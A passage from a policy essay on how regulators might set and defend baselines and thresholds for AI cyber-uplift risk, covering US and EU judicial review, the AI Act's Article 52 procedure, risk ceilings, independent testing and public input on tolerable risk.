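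It is hard to show that a system meets the limit. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. Engineers instead combine what they know about the parts. If two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The parts of an AI model don't have known, independent failure rates, and criminals will look for ways to make its safeguards fail together.

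An absolute limit per flight-hour also doesn't cap the total number of failures. If aircraft meet the limit exactly, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year should have one such failure in a century, and a fleet ten times as large should have one in a decade. Similarly, if a rule limited only the risk from each AI model, the total risk could still grow as companies released more models.

New Source Review limits total pollution with both absolute and relative rules. National standards limit how much pollution the air may contain, regardless of what each factory emitted in the past. In areas that meet those standards, pollution also may not rise more than a set amount above a baseline for the whole area. The baseline date is when the first major project applies for a permit after a date set in the regulation. Later increases from other sources count toward this allowed increase, including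 those from projects too small to need their own permit.

These limits helped EPA defend its ten-year window. It argued that New Source Review wasn't the main way to control existing plants, because the national standards and other programmes would keep cutting tens of millions of tons of emissions a year. A generous baseline does less damage when another rule limits total emissions. AI regulators have no similar limit on total risk, and one would be hard to write. Officials can measure sulphur dioxide with an air monitor, but for AI they would need risk models like the one for ransomware, where estimates from human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten.

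## Who may set the baseline, and how it can be challenged

An air monitor can measure sulphur dioxide, but people have to decide how much to allow and which past year to compare it with. AI rules need the same kind of decision about what people should be able to do. A company that dislikes the result will probably call it arbitrary, which can mean several different complaints, some much stronger than others.

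### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Suppose a regulator requires an outside audit of any model that raises novices' success at breaking into networks by 10 percentage points over a 2023 baseline. A developer whose model adds 10.4 points could object that:

- the threshold could just as well have been 11 points
- success on practice networks says little about attacks on real hospitals
- the regulator had no authority to choose 2023, or never explained why it did.

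The complaint about the exact number is correct but usually matters little. Any cut-off treats some nearly identical models differently, and a threshold of 11 would be just as awkward for a model that added 11.4. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compare an acceptable failure rate for an AI system to a speed limit, which society accepts knowing that some drivers who obey it will still crash. A limit of 48 km/h would probably work as well as one of 50, but without a limit, police would have to judge each driver separately, which would give them more room for favouritism.

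The exact threshold matters more when a lot depends on a difference smaller than the test's error. If the threshold is 10 points, the test is accurate to within 2, and crossing the threshold triggers a $5 million audit, a developer whose model adds 10.4 may have to pay for the audit only because of measurement error. A regulator can reduce this problem by phasing duties in, such as by requiring a cheap second test between 8 and 12 points. The threshold also matters if someone chose it to help a particular company, though the fault then lies in the reason for the choice. For example, a regulator might raise it to 11 after learning that a favoured company's model adds 10.4.

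A poor measure is a more serious fault than a poor threshold, because changing the threshold can't fix it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make this complaint about the EU's AI Act in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models. A small model that many hospitals rely on could do more damage than a huge one that few people use.

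No proxy tracks harm exactly, so a mismatch counts against a trigger only if a better measure is available at a reasonable cost. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with the rule's purpose. A threshold based on revenue or staff numbers makes sense if lawmakers want to protect start-ups, but much less sense if they want to prevent misuse, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

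Even a sensible baseline can be successfully challenged over the authority and reasons behind it. A company might have excellent reasons for choosing 2021 as its baseline, but it profits from the choice, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say in it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, but add that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

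### Researchers hand the choice back

The researchers who design AI thresholds mostly agree that they shouldn't make the final decision on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of when a modified model becomes a new one, and leave the threshold to policy and law.

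Pacchiardi and colleagues considered another part of the AI Act, which defines a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system. A change counts if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, the definition doesn't transfer to such models. Providers could instead try to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt one will appear soon.

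Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which a system must work, and that engineers then test whether the system meets the limit. They insist that the authority publish the rate beforehand and that affected people be able to contest it, but they don't specify how the authority should decide, because they consider that a question of governance.

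This division is not entirely clean, because researchers choose the benchmarks, the weights and the sample of models before a regulator chooses a threshold, and those choices can determine whether a given company is above it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the choice of method for measuring risk is itself political. Hacker and colleagues cite work suggesting that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can all legitimately model systemic risk in incompatible ways, with no principled way to choose between them.

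Politicians may also pass the decision on. The EU's legislators wrote a definition that depends on "the most advanced" models and left the Commission to apply it. The Commission asked outside experts how to do so, and they handed the choice of threshold back to the Commission. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns the uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. That flexibility is useful when models change quickly, but voters can't easily tell who made the decision. Hacker and colleagues also report another scholar's worry that this kind of rule has a weaker democratic basis than comparable rules for banks.

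### How each baseline affects legitimacy

Suppose a company releases a model that helps novices break into 25% of practice networks. With 2023 tools the rate was 5%, and no other current model raises it above 10%. A year later, a competitor releases a model that raises the rate to 45%, while the first model remains unchanged.

With a fixed 2023 baseline, the first model adds 20 points in both years. The developer can work out its duties long before release, and no company can change the comparison. But a fixed date loses some of its justification as it ages, because the officials who chose it knew nothing about later threats or defences and might not choose it again.

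Under a fixed date, old and new companies face the same test, but the burden is heavier for small ones. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but takes 40% of revenue from one with $5 million. This matters more as time passes, because ordinary models from small companies will eventually meet a trigger that once applied only to models from the leading companies. If the rule exempts models that were on the market before it began, it also gives an advantage to the companies that offered them.

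If the rule instead covers whichever models match the best available, it covers the first model in its first year but not its second. The developer's duties then end, even though the model is unchanged and a criminal can still use it to get into a quarter of the networks. That would be hard to explain to a hospital. Regulators with few staff have good reason to examine the leading models closely, since people may understand the newest abilities least, but this is a weak reason to let developers drop the safeguards on other models.

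This baseline favours followers. The leading company bears the heavier duties first, and a smaller one can reach the same ability a year later without them. Some people would consider that fair, because the leader usually has more money. But a follower can't be sure it will avoid the duties, since it doesn't know what its competitors will have released by the time its model is ready.

A rule that counts only what a model adds to competitors' products gives private companies the most influence over the baseline. If one company's model raises the best score from 10% to 25%, and a second company releases an equally good model a month later, the second model adds nothing, so its developer avoids the duties the first company had to accept. Each company then has a reason to wait for another to go first. A company could also publish the weights of a capable older model, then argue that its new product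 adds very little by comparison.

Large companies have a further advantage because they can afford to test their competitors' models thoroughly, while a start-up may lack both the staff and the access to do so.

A baseline of a world without AI isn't tied to any company, so it has a good claim to neutrality, but it becomes harder to observe every year. Regulators in other fields have worked with hypothetical baselines. American telephone companies had to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and state officials calculated the prices from the cost of the most efficient network anyone could build rather than the existing one. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted another court's view that such calculations have no right answers, "only better and worse estimates".

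A regulator can reasonably use a no-AI baseline even if nobody can observe it directly, but who estimates it matters a great deal. If every developer had to run its own trial with a control group, large companies could pay for several, while small ones might not be able to afford any. A regulator could instead estimate the no-AI success rate once, publish it, and require every developer to use it. The published rate would in effect be a fixed baseline, with the same advantages and the same tendency to become outdated.

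For deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, a published baseline that no developer controls is much more legitimate than one that changes with competitors' products.

### What American courts check

In the United States, courts can set aside a federal agency's rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The law firm Severson summarises the test as whether the rule is reasonable and reasonably explained. In one case it describes, the Federal Communications Commission dropped a limit on owning television stations. The agency had only fragmentary data about how this would affect stations owned by women and minorities, but the court accepted its explanation. An AI regulator could therefore probably act on uplift trials that are far from conclusive, provided it was honest about them.

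The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It later dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. Similarly, an AI regulator that abandoned a rule because of risk creep from a moving baseline would have to explain why it hadn't considered a fixed baseline first.

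Challenges to the exact number rarely succeed. The D.C. Circuit (2003), an appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, heard a dispute over which natural-gas pipelines fell under federal control. It asked whether the agency's line was within a "zone of reasonableness", not whether it was "precisely right". The D.C. Circuit (2009) also rejected almost all of a challenge to how EPA decided which areas had failed its standard for fine particles, where EPA had weighed nine factors and used no fixed cut-off.

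Courts defer less to a limit that isn't tied to the harm. In a case about sewage sludge spread on land, the D.C. Circuit (1994) sent back EPA's limits on chromium and selenium because EPA had set them at the 99th percentile of the levels in existing sludge without showing how they related to risk. An AI rule that based its threshold only on the best existing models could have the same weakness if the statute was about danger.

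In the same case, the court said it would let the agency decide where to draw the line unless the line seemed irrational or had dire consequences. The case-law site Syfert lists later decisions that repeat this, including one from 2004 about which gun dealers had to send the government extra records.

An agency can also lose because it didn't explain a technical adjustment. When the FCC allowed internet service over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio, it used measurements taken close to a line to estimate signal strength farther away. It assumed that the signal fell by 40 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. Radio operators thought the fall was closer to 20, which would leave the signal a hundred times as powerful at ten times the distance. The D.C. Circuit (2008) held that the FCC had not adequately explained its figure and had wrongly withheld parts of the studies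 it relied on.

AI tests need similar adjustments. If a regulator assumes that people could do twice as well with a model as they did in a trial, it should publish the evidence for doubling the result. But a challenger who wins in court may only get a longer explanation, as when the FCC reconsidered its figure and kept it in 2011.

A baseline may now be easier to challenge in court than a threshold. In the New Source Review case, the court accepted EPA's reading of "increases" partly because judges then deferred to agencies on unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still give agencies some discretion in setting numbers. If Congress required safeguards for AI models that "increase" the danger of cyberattacks, judges might decide what the increase is measured from and let the regulator decide how large an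 increase triggers the safeguards.

None of this applies to numbers that a legislature writes into law. California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is in a statute, so a challenger would generally need a constitutional argument. None of this applies to company frameworks either. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but that gives outsiders no general right to challenge the baseline the developer chose.

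### What European courts check

EU courts consider a measure proportionate if it is suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and its disadvantages are not out of proportion to its aims. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the AI Act's risk categories as this kind of balancing. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on the worker may be just as great.

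A developer could argue that an expensive outside audit is disproportionate if a cheap test would reveal the same danger. The argument would be much weaker if the regulator had already tried cheap tests and found that developers could easily manipulate them.

When a decision depends on complex science, EU judges generally look for a manifest error, such as wrong facts or important evidence that officials ignored, rather than repeat the assessment. In *Alpharma* (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty about the danger to people. In *Pfizer*, decided the same day, it held that EU institutions may reject their scientific advisers' opinion but must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

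Under these legal tests, most AI thresholds would probably survive a challenge if they were carefully explained. A developer could not establish a manifest error just by showing that its score would rise with a different set of equally good benchmarks, because that would only show that the choice was debatable. It would have a much better case if it could show that the Commission had used results from a faulty test, like the one that made DeepSeek-R1 look like a poor model.

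### Disputing a classification under Article 52

Most developers would rather persuade the Commission than sue it. The AI Act gives them a procedure for this, which the European Commission's *Article 52* summarises from the law as it stood on 27 July 2026:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold or having high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will.
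2. It may include arguments that the model doesn't present systemic risks.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects those arguments.
4. If the Commission has designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, with new evidence.

The burden of proof is on the developer. Under *Article 52*, it must show that its model should "exceptionally" avoid this classification because of the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission must reject arguments that aren't good enough, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. An inconclusive test therefore counts against the developer at this stage.

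For a model below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify designation using the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. It can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The leading models may improve a great deal during the six months a developer waits. The developer could then argue that this improvement is new evidence, because its own model no longer matches the most advanced ones. If the Commission agreed, the model would lose its designation without having changed. If the Commission refused, it would be fixing the comparison with the most advanced models at the date of designation. The Commission would need to publish an explanation in either case, because other developers would rely on it.

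The procedure is only for disputes about a particular model. A developer can use it to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. To argue that "most advanced" is the wrong comparison, the developer would have to go to court or persuade legislators to change the law.

The procedure is also mainly for developers. A hospital that believes the Commission should have designated a dangerous model has no equivalent right to demand that it do so. The hospital could write to the Commission or try to interest the scientific panel, but it would have trouble suing, since EU courts generally require private challengers to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. American environmental groups were in a better position when they sued over EPA's ten-year window. A procedure that only developers can start will tend to correct overly strict classifications more often than overly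 lenient ones.

### Publishing reasons and several baselines

The easiest remedy is for whoever chooses a baseline to explain the choice in public. *EPA's Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold* is devoted to one number in the American agency's assessment of pesticide residues in food, the percentile of the population whose exposure must be safe on a given day. The choice deserves an explanation because, even at the 99.9th percentile, 300,000 people in a country of 300 million are above the threshold.

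American law also requires EPA to explain any important difference between an air-quality standard it proposes and the recommendations of its scientific advisory committee, as the D.C. Circuit (2002) noted. An AI regulator could have a similar committee to advise on baselines and elicitation.

But people can justify different limits with the same evidence. In 2008 the EPA administrator set the limit for ozone at 75 parts per billion, above the 60 to 70 that the committee had recommended. Two years later a new administrator, appointed by a president of the other party, proposed a limit between 60 and 70 based on the same scientific record. The White House stopped the change in 2011. Both administrators could give reasons, because the evidence showed the harm at each level and someone still had to decide how much harm was acceptable.

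Developers could also report their results against several baselines, such as 2023 and the best existing model. There is then no need to argue about which baseline is right unless the choice changes whether a model meets the trigger, as it does for the four-task total in the earlier example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a related technique from climate planning, testing each option against many plausible futures, but cautions that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI.

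A developer that publishes four comparisons could emphasise the one that suits it. A rule can prevent this by naming in advance the one baseline that triggers duties and requiring the others for information only. Extra baselines also cost money, especially if each needs its own control group, so a regulator might require them only for models near the threshold.

### Ceilings and expiry dates

A ceiling on total risk would stop many small increases from adding up without limit. Many industries combine a ceiling with a softer rule for risks below it, as British nuclear regulators do. According to Koessler and colleagues, the softer rule typically requires a company to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this rule vague and worry that it discourages innovation.

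A ceiling would also raise a question of fairness. Suppose risk stands at 100, the ceiling is 150, and each new model adds 10. The first five developers use up the whole allowance, and the sixth has to keep its model off the market even though it is no more dangerous than theirs. This would greatly benefit incumbents. A regulator could instead require every developer to reduce its contribution when a newcomer arrives, or auction the allowance, though that would favour rich companies. Either option would be hard to carry out while estimates of total risk are so poor.

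Expiry dates would force someone to reconsider a baseline before it became badly outdated. An American telephone rule shows why this could help. In 1999 the FCC decided to relax its price controls wherever competitors had installed equipment in enough of a phone company's buildings, which it treated as a proxy for competition. Long-distance companies argued in *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* that the rule was arbitrary, but the court upheld it in 2001. In 2012 the FCC suspended this test because evidence had accumulated that it was a poor guide to where competition existed. A proxy can survive a court challenge and still turn out to be wrong, and in this case the agency took over a decade to act.

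Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as the number, which would have been the right fix in that case. But if a threshold expires automatically when officials miss the deadline for replacing it, a company with good lawyers has a strong incentive to delay the replacement. It would be safer to keep the old threshold in force until a new one is ready, and to require officials to publish a review every year or two. The drawback is that developers may have to follow an outdated rule for a while.

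### Who does the measuring

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if companies choose the method for measuring their own risk. Independent testers have less reason to choose convenient assumptions, but they know less about the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about criminals and society's weak points. A good test would probably need both kinds of information.

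Levy and Perl favour tests that outsiders can repeat without seeing inside the model. The method is also clear about how many tests it needs. To estimate a rate to within a margin t, with a chance α of being wrong in one direction, a standard bound gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Testers need about 5,800 attempts to measure a model's success rate at hacking to within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence, which is feasible for a computer. Levy and Perl also use the aviation limit of one failure in a billion. With a margin of error that small, the same formula would require more than 2 × 10¹⁸ tests. Levy and Perl's method covers random disturbances, such as glare in a car's camera, but not deliberate attacks, so it would suit braking systems much better than a rule about criminals.

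Independence doesn't guarantee legitimacy. A laboratory that depends on developers for access or payment may hesitate to report results that are unfavorable to them, and a government laboratory may keep its methods secret to protect the test. A regulator could publish the method and the result while keeping the test questions private.

### Asking the public how much risk to accept

Several researchers want to ask the people who would bear a risk how much of it is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals for public input and for panels drawn from different groups. There is precedent in nuclear regulation. The American regulator consulted the public when setting its safety goals, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

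Regulators have mostly used other methods. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as driving, and many copied limits from other industries. Copying doesn't settle much, because those limits differ so widely that a regulator could find a precedent for almost any number. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A British body accepts a level of risk for transporting dangerous substances that is a thousand times the level a Swiss office considers unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

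It is hard to set a baseline by asking people directly. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% said they were optimistic or excited, but no official could turn those answers into a threshold. Open consultations often attract organised groups. Bommasani and colleagues' draft report drew more than 60 responses, the vast majority from universities, businesses and non-profits.

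A randomly chosen panel with time to learn about the subject could answer a more useful question, such as whether its members would accept one extra hospital break-in a year in their region in return for software that helps every small business fix its security. The panel wouldn't need to understand Q-values or principal components, because experts could translate its answer into a threshold. That translation would still involve judgement, so the panel should see what the threshold would mean for real models before the regulator adopts it.

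Public input would still leave out some of the people affected. Companies sell AI models across borders, so a risk that a Californian panel accepts could affect a hospital in Kenya. A regulator can use public input to justify the limits it sets at home, but that input doesn't authorize Californians to accept a risk on behalf of people elsewhere.
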